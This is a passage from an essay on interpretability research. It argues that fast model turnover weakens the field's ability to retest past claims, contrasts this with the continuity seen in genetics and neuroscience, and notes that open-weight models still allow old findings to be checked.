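The models that interpretability researchers study also change much faster than the human genome. The genome was effectively the same in 2019 as in 2003, so Border and colleagues could test a 16-year-old claim directly. AI companies release new models every few months, and a method that fails on one may work on the next. This makes it harder to tell whether a field left a method because of evidence or because the evidence had gone out of date.

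Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists first studied what single selective cells explained, then the information that many cells carry jointly, and later how the activity of whole populations changes over time. They could keep their earlier findings because they were still studying brains. Recordings from face-selective cells remained useful after the field turned to populations, and later experiments showed that these cells contribute to the perception of faces. Interpretability researchers who change both their unit of study and the model they study lack this continuity.

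Interpretability researchers have one advantage over neuroscientists and geneticists because they can keep an exact copy of an old network. Anyone can still run InceptionV1, GPT-2 or Pythia and use current tools to test claims made in 2020 or 2023. This would be equivalent to Border and colleagues' test, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Outsiders can't do this with Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because Anthropic has never released its weights.
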